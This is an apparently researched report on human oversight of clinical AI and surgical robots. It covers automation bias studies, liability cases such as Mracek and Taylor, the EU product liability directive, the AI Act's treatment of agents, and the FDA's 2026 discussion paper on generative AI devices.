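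However, five specialists who agree are a stronger check than the one doctor on duty. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that a second reader corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms caused by harmless large calcium deposits, 46% of those caused by harmless small deposits and only 21% of those caused by benign masses. A hospital that knew only the overall correction rate would not know that its safeguard was weakest for masses.

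Doctors may also overrule the AI when it is right. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, counted how often doctors were right when they disagreed with the AI. Consultants were right in 145 of 319 disagreements (45%) and junior residents in 278 of 838 (33%), so both groups would have been wrong more often than right if they had always overruled the AI in these cases.

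Chanda and colleagues' published results show both the errors that reviewers remove and the ones they add. Their counts imply the following totals for the doctors' final answers.

| | Doctor finally right | Doctor finally wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| AI wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |

The doctors avoided 31 of the AI's 92 errors, but they also gave 67 wrong answers where the AI was right, mostly because they had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt the AI's. The AI's advice raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the AI alone would have been right 87.5% of the time, so their review added more errors than it removed. However, these were multiple-choice questions, which leave out what a doctor learns by examining the patient, where a human reviewer would have the clearest advantage.

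Experiments in other fields have shown a similar ordering. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better performer, human or AI, working alone. The combination tended to beat both where people outperformed the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people.

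In medicine, *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians with a language model outperformed clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures. The effects varied widely, and there was a substantial risk of publication bias. The trials that *AI Consilium* summarises give little sign that adding a doctor improves on the AI. In one of them, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians received the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. *AI Consilium* notes that clinicians did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but that clinicians and AI together did not automatically outperform the AI alone.

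If AI systems keep improving, these results imply that routine human review will improve accuracy less and eventually reduce it. This is a strong argument for letting a proven device act alone. But it concerns average accuracy, and a hospital may care more about a few terrible errors than about many small ones. If a reviewer caused ten harmless delays and prevented one fatal overdose over 1,000 cases, she would lower the accuracy score, but most patients would still want her there. To settle the matter, researchers would have to weight errors by the harm they cause, and the studies above mostly count all errors equally.

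### Oversight that only reassures

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can leave people worse protected than having no such rule. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies then make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because officials can point to the person overseeing the algorithm instead of asking whether it should be used at all.

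Melanie Fink, a legal scholar at Leiden University, raises a similar concern in *Human Oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act* (2025). She argues that requiring human oversight can lend legitimacy to systems that the overseers cannot correct.

The physicians in the Pakistani trial show how this could happen in a hospital. They had the authority to reject ChatGPT's advice and more training in AI than many doctors will ever get. An inspector checking a hospital's paperwork would probably have been satisfied with them, but flawed advice still lowered their scores by 14 points. The American exemption for decision-support software that a professional can check is an example of the legitimising effect.

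Experiments support Green's claim that people often fail to correct machines. Green's other claim, that oversight rules lead institutions to adopt systems they would otherwise have refused, is harder to test because it requires knowing what they would have done without the rules. Green was writing about government, where an official may never learn whether a decision about benefits or bail was right. A hospital often does find out, from a biopsy or the patient's recovery, and can use the result to check its reviewers.

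The strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Better design should therefore reduce at least some of it, so it would also be premature to treat the failures as fixed human traits.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* provides some of the best evidence for this. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases using advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour and a numerical rating generated by three other language models. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

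That is a worthwhile gain from a change to a screen, but it depends on the other models recognising the error, so it would help least with mistakes that all of them share. A green light beside a wrong answer might make it more persuasive than no light. Other features have helped less. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not eliminate the effect.

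Training has mixed results too. The 20-hour course did not protect the physicians in Pakistan, while three rounds of a resuscitation drill cut the response time by almost half. This may be because the course was general and the drill rehearsed one emergency, but a physical routine is also easier to practise than scepticism. Training can also make clinicians too sceptical. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing the AI make a mistake, even when it was performing as well as expected. Such clinicians would reject more of the AI's advice, both good and bad.

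Hospitals should therefore measure whether a particular reviewer works as a safeguard. To estimate the share of errors she catches to within about 10 percentage points, a hospital needs to see her respond to roughly 96 of them. If the AI is wrong once in 44 readings, as in the pathology trial, she would have to review about 4,200 readings to encounter that many errors naturally. A practice set with known errors mixed in would provide the estimate in days, provided the errors are rare enough that she does not start looking for them. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals also audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators.

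Green could accept much of this. He wants agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public review. So his dispute with the defenders of oversight is mainly about what should happen when a rule requires human oversight that nobody has yet tested.

No single kind of study could supply all the evidence. Randomised trials with planted errors can show that bad advice causes bad decisions, but not how often this happens in a clinic, because they make the AI wrong in a third or a half of the cases. Records from routine care, like those in the colonoscopy studies, measure real performance but can also reflect other changes in the clinic at the time. Drills measure how quickly people respond when they expect trouble. Adverse-event reports reveal failures that nobody thought to rehearse, but not how often they happen.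 For a given pump or robot, the most direct test would be to give staff an unexpected fault on a simulator they use in ordinary training sessions and time them from the first sign of trouble until the correction takes effect.

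## Who is responsible when a person could have intervened

Response times on a simulator would also matter to a court. After an accident, a lawyer will ask whether the person in charge could have stopped the machine, and how quickly. If nobody could have stopped it, only the manufacturer and the hospital can be held responsible. If someone was assigned to use a stop control, her failure to press it in time becomes a possible cause of the injury, and the manufacturer can blame her. Override rules therefore affect who pays damages, even when their only purpose is safety.

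### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that blame for an automated system's failure often falls on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they may have had little control over, which protects the technology.

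One of her examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Part of the reactor core melted after a valve stuck open and the operators shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from a misleading tank reading. Elish accepts that they made the accident worse, but she objects to ending the inquiry there, because managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite a recurring fault.

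Her account of aircraft autopilots is closer to medical override. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had met its specification, so formally only the pilots had failed. A surgeon using a robot could likewise have to explain why she didn't press the stop button sooner, because the manufacturer can show that the button worked.

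Criminal blame and the duty to pay can fall on different parties. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in safety features, which might have braked in time, were disabled while Uber's software was driving. Uber settled with the victim's family, but prosecutors charged only the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

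Elish gives a medical counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine released radiation but displayed an error, as if it had delivered nothing, so the technician repeated the dose. Lawsuits and newspapers blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The technician was hard to blame because she could not have known about the fault. A clear alarm and a stop button protect patients, but they also make it easier to blame whoever misses the alarm.

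Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame, and she left legal liability aside. Courts do not always stop at the nearest person.

### What two da Vinci lawsuits decided

To win a malpractice claim against a clinician in the United States, an injured patient must show that the clinician fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused the injury. The patient can also bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer, which requires showing that a defect in the device's construction, design or warnings caused the injury. A hospital can be liable for its own failures, such as letting an unprepared surgeon use a robot. Most of this is state law, so the details vary by state.

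Roland Mracek had his prostate removed in Pennsylvania in June 2005. According to Kelly (2009), the trial judge in *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, the da Vinci robot began showing error messages partway through. The team restarted it several times, and a representative of its maker, Intuitive Surgical, came to the operating room but could not get it working. The surgeon finished with ordinary keyhole instruments, which took about 45 minutes to set up. Mracek, who afterwards suffered from erectile dysfunction and daily pain, sued Intuitive Surgical.

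In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, Judge Kelly ruled against the patient, Mracek, without a trial. Another court had found that jurors can see for themselves that a chicken-cutting machine with exposed blades needs a guard, but they would need an expert to tell them whether a surgical robot was defective, and Mracek had none. Pennsylvania law also lets a patient infer a defect from a malfunction if he rules out other reasonable causes, but Kelly accepted the company's argument that the surgeon's many decisions during the operation could be such causes. Mracek also had no evidence that the malfunction had caused his injury. The appeals court upheld the ruling mainly for that reason, in an opinion that does not bind later courts (Barry, 2010).

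The surgeon in this case noticed the failure, took over and completed the operation, which is all an override rule could require. But a takeover adds human decisions to the chain of events, which can make it harder for a patient to show that the machine was at fault.

Fred Taylor's 2008 prostate surgery in Washington state raised the separate question of who should have received warnings from the robot's manufacturer, Intuitive. His surgeon had removed at least 80 prostates by open surgery but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Intuitive advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery, but Taylor's index was 39 and he had had three such operations. The surgeon found a tear in Taylor's rectal wall and switched to open surgery. Taylor never fully recovered and died about four years later. The doctors and the hospital settled,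 and a jury then found that Intuitive had warned the surgeon adequately.

Intuitive relied on the learned-intermediary rule. Under this rule, the manufacturer of a prescription drug or device meets its duty to warn the patient by warning the doctor, who knows the patient and decides what to tell him. The Washington Supreme Court set the verdict aside and ordered a new trial. Justice Owens (2017), in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.*, held that the company also had to warn the hospital that bought the robot, because the hospital decides which surgeons may use it. She noted that an aircraft manufacturer gives its manual to the airline as well as the pilots. Experts had testified that surgeons need 150 to 250 operations to become confident with the robot, while this hospital required two supervised ones.

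A dissenting justice agreed that Intuitive owed the hospital a warning but disagreed that a patient could sue over a warning owed to someone else. Yeary (2017), writing on a product liability blog, called the duty unprecedented. Washington's hospital association also sided with Intuitive, arguing that hospitals are not best placed to choose a patient's procedure. The association may also have worried that a hospital with a warning on file is easier to blame for ignoring it.

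The *Taylor* ruling doesn't fit Elish's pattern, since the court considered the responsibility of the hospital and the manufacturer, not only the surgeon's. But it allowed the jury to consider whether the surgeon's negligence was a "superseding cause", a later act that relieves the manufacturer of liability, because he had ignored specific warnings.

The machine did not operate by itself in either case. In its terminology, the FDA assumes that the surgeon is always in direct control. Lee and colleagues point out that this makes her entirely responsible for the safety of the procedure. They list legal responsibility for automated steps as one of the open questions.

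Federal law could expose surgeons to more lawsuits as robots become more autonomous. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval protects a device's manufacturer from most state-law claims about the device's design and warnings. Most surgical robots are instead cleared through the 510(k) route, which mostly doesn't provide this protection. If the FDA required premarket approval for highly autonomous robots, patients could lose many of their claims against manufacturers and have more reason to sue surgeons.

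### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985 and makes it easier to sue a manufacturer. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. A patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused his injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public can rightly expect or the law requires.

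Under the directive, a warning does not make a defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, and the directive's introduction gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. A manufacturer that relies on a surgeon to watch a cutter closely for half an hour would therefore have difficulty arguing that a lapse was unforeseeable. If a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the harm, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation. A surgeon who stops a robot late appears to be such a third party.

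The rule is different when the injured person is also the one who failed to act. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the patient's own fault contributed to the harm. A patient who ignores the alarm on her malfunctioning insulin pump could therefore receive less compensation than a patient whose surgeon ignored an alarm.

The directive also lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs, once a patient has shown that his claim is plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered, including a legal requirement to keep logs. Article 14 of the AI Act could become such a requirement from August 2028 if lawmakers leave medical devices under it, so inadequate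 provision for human oversight might help to prove a defect.

Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The directive's examples include innovative medical devices and machine learning. Manufacturers can rebut all of these presumptions. They can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products.

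Mracek would have had a better chance under these rules, but he might still have lost. The court could have ordered Intuitive to hand over the robot's error logs, which might have made up for his lack of evidence about the defect. He would still have had to show that the malfunction was a likely cause of his injuries, and erectile dysfunction is common after prostate surgery even when the equipment works.

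Unlike an EU regulation, a directive needs national legislation to take effect between a patient and a company. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had passed its law and ten other member states had published drafts. It also describes notable differences between the texts, even though the directive forbids countries to adopt stricter or more lenient rules. Ireland, home to many device manufacturers, had not published a draft five days before the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government said it would be on time.

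Robots already in hospitals will stay under the 1985 rules, so Eversheds Sutherland expects the old and new rules to run side by side for a time (*Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026). A software update that substantially modifies an older robot could bring it under the new rules.

The directive does not cover surgeons or hospitals as providers of care. Their liability depends on national law, usually on whether they were at fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Patients may therefore find it easier to sue the manufacturer than the hospital, even when the hospital's staffing was the main problem.

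### A stop that comes two seconds late

Suppose a robot is milling a patient's thigh bone under a plan that the surgeon has approved. A software fault sends the cutter off the planned path at 4 mm per second. A surgeon who reacted well would stop it after one second, but this one takes three, and the cutter severs a nerve. (The numbers are invented.)

Whether the extra two seconds mattered depends on how far the nerve was from the path. If it was 3 mm away, the cutter reached it in three quarters of a second, before even a good surgeon would have reacted. If it was 8 mm away, the cutter took two seconds, and a prompt stop would have saved the nerve.

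| | Nerve 3 mm from the path | Nerve 8 mm from the path |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon, US | Probably not liable, because a prompt stop would not have helped | Liable if a competent surgeon would have stopped sooner |
| Manufacturer, US | Liable if the patient proves that a defect caused the injury | The same, but it can blame the surgeon for some or all of the harm |
| Surgeon, EU | Depends on national law, but the late stop again made no difference | Depends on national law, usually on whether she was at fault |
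| Manufacturer, EU | Liable for a defect even if it was not careless | The same, and the late stop probably does not reduce what it owes the patient |

Suppose the nerve was 8 mm away, the damage comes to one million dollars or euros, and a court considers the manufacturer 70% responsible and the surgeon 30%. In many US states, each would owe only their own share, so if the surgeon could pay just 200,000 of her 300,000, the patient would lose the other 100,000. Under the EU directive, he could claim the whole million from the manufacturer, which might then try to recover 300,000 from the surgeon under national law.

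The manufacturer would argue that the surgeon agreed to supervise the robot, that the stop button worked, and that she was the last person who could have prevented the injury. In the United States, it might also argue that her delay was a superseding cause. That argument looks weaker here than in *Taylor* because slow reactions are very predictable in people watching a machine, whereas the surgeon in *Taylor* had disregarded specific advice about which patients to choose.

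The surgeon would reply that her approval should not count against her, because the robot failed to follow the plan she had approved. It would count against her if the plan itself had been wrong and she had missed the error. She could also dispute the one-second benchmark. If the manufacturer's own tests showed that trained surgeons typically need three seconds, she was not late, and the manufacturer had sold the robot knowing that people could not stop it in time. She might add that a needless stop also has risks, so a patient could sue her for stopping the robot too early as well as too late.

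Both could blame the hospital if it had trained her poorly or asked her to supervise two operating rooms at once. No court has yet applied the new directive, and in the United States it is still unsettled how much attention the law should require of someone supervising a robot that is usually right.

### Manufacturers that accept liability

Some manufacturers of autonomous devices accept responsibility for their products' decisions. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye-screening software IDx-DR, accepts liability for the software's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. Its founder, the eye specialist Michael Abràmoff, argues that a family doctor should not be held responsible for a diagnosis she is not trained to check. Doctronic has also taken out malpractice insurance for the AI that renews prescriptions in Utah.

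The American Medical Association has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for the system's errors and must accept it, for instance by carrying insurance. The association also wants any organisation that requires doctors to use an AI system to bear the liability if that requirement prevents the doctors from reducing the risk. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, put more weight on the clinician in 2024, advising that doctors remain responsible for how they use AI and accountable for resulting harm.

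These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a doctor can be responsible for choosing a tool and acting on its result without being responsible for an error she could not have detected. Digital Diagnostics should be responsible if IDx-DR misses eye disease, while the clinic should be responsible if the software recommends a specialist and the clinic never tells the patient. A company's voluntary promise to accept liability also depends on its insurance, since a large claim could bankrupt a small company.

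Responsibility is harder to assign when a robot cuts while a surgeon watches. The manufacturer benefits from the surgeon's presence, because regulators count her ability to intervene as protection for the patient. It would therefore be reasonable to hold the manufacturer liable for an injury if the surgeon reacted at least as fast as the manufacturer's own tests predicted.

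## Which rules reach AI agents and what regulators propose

Courts can decide who pays for an injury whatever kind of product caused it, but rules on approval, oversight and stop controls apply only to products in categories that the law defines. Device law, machinery law and the AI Act have no category for AI agents, so whether they apply depends on what an agent is for and what it is connected to.

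### What brings a product under each law

Medical device law applies to products with a medical purpose. In the United States, AI is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, as the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains. The FDA does not usually regulate AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling or billing. It judges intent mainly from how a company describes, designs and sells its product. European device law also relies on the purpose the manufacturer states in its labels, instructions and advertising.

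European machinery law applies to physical machines that have a drive system and linked parts, at least one of which moves. It covers software by itself only if the software performs a safety function and its maker sells it separately.

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act because it is a regulated product, as most diagnostic software is, or because it has a use listed in Annex III. These uses include recruitment, decisions about who is entitled to public healthcare services, and the triage of emergency patients.

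### Three agents

Whether a hospital agent that orders drugs is a medical device depends on its task. Device law probably does not apply to an agent that reorders stock when a pharmacy shelf runs low, because that task is administrative. An agent that reads a patient's chart and orders a blood thinner for her is a device, because it is treating disease. The American exemption for decision-support software would not apply, because it covers recommendations to a professional and this agent acts on its own conclusion. In Europe the agent would need review by a notified body, and would therefore be high-risk AI from August 2028 unless lawmakers first move devices out of the AI Act's direct requirements.

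Many products will be somewhere in between. An agent that types up an order the doctor dictated looks clerical, but if it fills in a dose she forgot to mention, it has made a treatment decision.

Suppose a second agent controls a robot in a nursing home that fetches objects and helps residents out of bed. In Europe, the robot counts as machinery, so it needs a stop control. If its manufacturer intends it to compensate for a disability, it is also a medical device and must meet any machinery requirements that are more specific than those in device law. The United States has no such general machinery law, but the FDA regulates powered patient lifts as medical devices.

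The nursing home might also buy the agent separately and connect it to a robot it already owns. European law may treat this as a "substantial modification", meaning a change the manufacturer did not plan and that creates enough new risk to require extra protective measures. The nursing home would then take on the manufacturer's duties for whatever it changed, and few nursing homes could carry them out.

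The third agent is an office assistant that writes emails and books meetings. An employee asks it whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner. The vendor sells the assistant for office work, so it is probably not a medical device in the US or the EU, and answering questions is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Some lighter duties apply, such as making sure people know they are dealing with AI. If the vendor advertised the software to clinics as a source of dosing advice, it would probably become a medical device even if the code stayed the same.

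| Agent | Medical device law | EU machinery law | High-risk under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders drugs for a patient | Yes | No | Yes, as a device |
| Restocks the pharmacy | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Controls a care robot | If the robot has a medical purpose | Yes, for the robot | If the robot is a device that needs a notified body |
| Office assistant asked about a drug | Probably not | No | Probably not, unless someone gives it a listed use |

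A wrong answer about ibuprofen could make the employee bleed, no matter who sold her the software. Device law deals with what a company claims its product does. That worked well for insulin pumps, which could only pump insulin, but a general-purpose agent can do medical work that nobody claimed it could do.

### Agents without a fixed purpose in the AI Act

The AI Act does not mention agents, but they easily fit its definition of an AI system, which covers software that works with some autonomy and can influence physical or virtual environments. The high-risk test is harder to apply to agents because most of it depends on the system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A general-purpose agent can draft contracts and rank job applicants even if its provider specified neither use.

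Read literally, the Act does not treat a general-purpose agent as high-risk until somebody gives it a high-risk purpose. Article 25 then makes that party the provider. A hospital that told such an agent to triage emergency patients would take on a provider's duties, including the duty to design human oversight into software it did not write. The original developer would normally have to provide the hospital with information and technical access, but it could avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms of service that clearly rules out high-risk uses.

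Oueslati and Staes-Polet read the Act more strictly in *Ahead of the Curve* (2025), an analysis for the think tank The Future Society. They argue that a general-purpose agent could count as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses and takes adequate precautions against them. Article 75 gives this reading some support because it provides for evaluations of general-purpose systems that customers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. Lawmakers therefore seem to have expected the high-risk requirements to apply to some of these systems.

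The stricter reading puts the duty on the company best able to build in a control. It would also make almost every capable assistant high-risk by default, because almost all can rank job applicants. The requirements for listed uses do not apply until December 2027, so no court has had to choose between the two readings.

The Act separately regulates the most powerful general-purpose models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for their developers that lists loss of control over a model among the risks to assess. That obligation applies wherever the model is used, but it does not give a nurse a way to stop a particular agent on her ward.

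### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a paper about how to regulate devices that depend on generative AI. According to the FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The agency also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

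The FDA intends to write rules eventually. Rick Abramson, who directs its Digital Health Center of Excellence, has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). That could take years. The agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents came years after that, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

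The FDA proposes to judge each function of a device on two scales. One grades how independently the function acts, in four steps: it gives information that does not direct the user, gives information that directs the user to do something, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts fully autonomously. The other grades how serious it would be to rely on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps manufacturers through FDA review, reports how the agency ranks example uses of the software. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, even though the software only gives information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing an antibiotic for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting the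 orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive, and software that sends everyone to hospital is also making an error.

The second scale corrects a weakness of the 0-to-5 scale for surgical robots, which grades autonomy but not the danger of the procedure. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the pair of scales to ISO 14971, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. She explains that as a function becomes more autonomous, oversight decreases and a wrong output becomes more likely to cause harm.

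That holds only if the supervisor catches a good share of the errors. Suppose one agent proposes a wrong drug order 2% of the time and the supervising doctor stops a quarter of those, so 1.5% of its orders reach patients with a mistake. A second agent acts alone and is wrong 1% of the time. The second agent would rate as riskier on the FDA's scale, but the first harms more patients. A manufacturer that wants credit for supervision should have to show how many errors the supervisors stop.

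Covington also notes that the FDA does not say how the scales relate to device classes I to III, how much evidence it would expect at each point, or which functions are devices. Because of this last gap, the vendor of the office assistant learns little from the paper.

### Testing software the way medicine tests doctors

Generative AI accepts open-ended questions, so no manufacturer can test every input. According to Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026), the FDA points out that clinicians are not tested on every scenario they might meet either. They pass examinations and practise under supervision, and the agency is considering a similar approach for devices.

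The examination would be a set of benchmarks that test the finished product, not just the language model inside it. Innolitics lists ten elements. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, keeping to the intended task when users try to push the device beyond it, and expressing uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill, such as calculating doses by weight and asking the right follow-up questions. Two test whether results are consistent across repeated runs and different groups of patients, and the last covers agents.

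The supervised practice could take five forms, which expose patients to the device to different degrees. A manufacturer might run the device on old records, run it live with its outputs hidden from staff ("shadow deployment"), have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge its handling of real cases, or carry out a prospective study. The FDA would not expect a prospective study for every device. For questions with no single right answer, it suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice".

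Shadow deployment, in which the software's outputs are hidden from staff, suits software that gives one answer at a time but fits agents badly. If a hidden agent decides to order a blood test, nobody draws the blood, so the agent has no result to respond to. Only the first step is realistic, and the hospital has to simulate the rest. Staff also can't correct outputs they don't see, so the trial can't show whether they would step in. Trials with actors could test both the agent's later steps and staff intervention if the researchers planted some errors.

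The comparison with doctors is also limited. An examiner who passes a medical student can assume he has many abilities she hasn't tested, such as noticing when a patient turns blue. Software that answers difficult questions about kidney disease may still fail at something no examiner thought to test. Public benchmarks also lose their value when the questions were in a model's training data, a problem the FDA acknowledges.

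### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

According to Innolitics, the FDA is considering whether it could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring once a device is on the market. Manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians check a sample of real cases, and watch for gradual changes in performance. The agency also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this monitoring, and how a manufacturer should respond when the developer of the underlying language model updates it.

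Monitoring can catch rare errors that trials often miss. If an agent makes a dangerous mistake once in 2,000 orders, a hospital network that places 10,000 orders a week would see about five in the first week, and a good monitoring system might find them quickly. But those mistakes would affect real patients, while errors in a simulated trial harm nobody. Relying more on monitoring and less on trials is therefore easier to accept for renewing a skin cream than for starting a clot-dissolving drug.

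Innolitics strongly favours the exchange, partly because studies before sale can bankrupt a small company. Lenz is more sceptical that it will happen. She writes that the FDA's existing guidance already allows data collected after sale to settle some doubts, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on this. She adds that the FDA may need new powers for some of its monitoring ideas. The exchange also depends on companies being unable to quietly drop the monitoring. In an earlier consultation, the device industry group AdvaMed warned against "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" for monitoring, according to MedTech Dive. If regulators eased the tests before sale and left monitoring to each company's judgement, patients would lose some protection with no guarantee that monitoring would replace it.

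### What the FDA asks about agents

The FDA describes agentic systems as ones that plan and carry out multistep tasks or use external tools. According to Covington, the agency proposes no separate framework for them. It says some will be devices and others will not, and asks whether those that are devices need additional evaluation and oversight. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports a concern that agents leave fewer chances for human review.

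The benchmark element for agents comes closest to a rule on override. In Innolitics' summary, it would test whether an agent keeps its plans within safe limits, recognises when a tool has failed, and has human checkpoints before irreversible actions. These checkpoints are much like those for a surgical robot that needs human approval to cut but not to move its camera.

Irreversible steps are harder to identify in an agent's work than in surgery. A drug order can be cancelled until a nurse gives the drug, so the order may not need approval if someone competent checks it before then. On a busy ward, though, the nurse may assume that a doctor has checked it. An email giving a patient a wrong diagnosis cannot be taken back, even though sending it looks like office work.

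The FDA has already cleared at least one narrow product of this kind, software from the company UpDoc, through the 510(k) route in December 2025. According to Innolitics, the software's language model talks to the patient under a clinician's supervision, but the treatment rule comes from a fixed protocol, not from the model.

### What commenters told the FDA

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS's *GenAI* reported on the consultation, and their advice differed widely. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026.

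In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using the two scales to decide how much evidence a product needs, but does not want them to become, in effect, a new classification system. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because otherwise two companies could rate the same product differently. It also warns against sharp boundaries, since manufacturers would design their products to fall just on the favourable side.

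The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it thinks the word suggests a general, humanlike ability. It would rather have the FDA test specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and state where the system is unreliable. This criticism is fair, and accepting it would leave most of the ten benchmarks intact.

The Chamber also wants the scale for consequences to account for any qualified person who reviews the output before it affects care. This proposal is less convincing, because the FDA's other scale already places supervised functions below autonomous ones. A manufacturer would get credit for the same reviewer twice, possibly without evidence that the reviewer catches errors.

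*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. A hospital can measure how often its doctors reject an agent's orders, but it usually cannot see why the agent proposed them or what changed in the last update.

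Commentators also disagree about whether the FDA can do all this under current law. Mondaq's commentary on the break from the past argues that the approach would almost certainly require changes to the statute, while Lenz thinks the ideas for testing before sale fit existing processes. The disagreement predates the paper. In January 2025, AdvaMed maintained that the FDA's powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*).

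Congress may partly settle which rules apply. Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician who chairs the Senate health committee, has released a draft bill that would specify which AI health products belong to the FDA and which to the federal office for health information technology. It would also let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). House lawmakers separately want to bar AI from denying insurance claims as medically unnecessary. Their proposal covers the decision to deny a claim, so it would apply whether or not the software counts as a device.

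### Human approval in other official work

Singapore has gone further than the FDA in specifying when an agent should wait for human approval. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* for organisations that use agents in any sector. It advises them to limit in advance what an agent can access and do, and to require a person's approval at set checkpoints, particularly before irreversible actions such as making a payment or deleting data. The authority recognises that people who approve many requests may stop reading them, and recommends checking whether the oversight still works.

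The framework avoids the problem of intended purpose because its checkpoints depend on the action. The office assistant would need approval before deleting a file, whatever its vendor sold it for. But the framework is only advice, so an organisation that ignores it breaks no law. A wrong answer about ibuprofen would also probably not trigger a checkpoint, since answering a question looks harmless.

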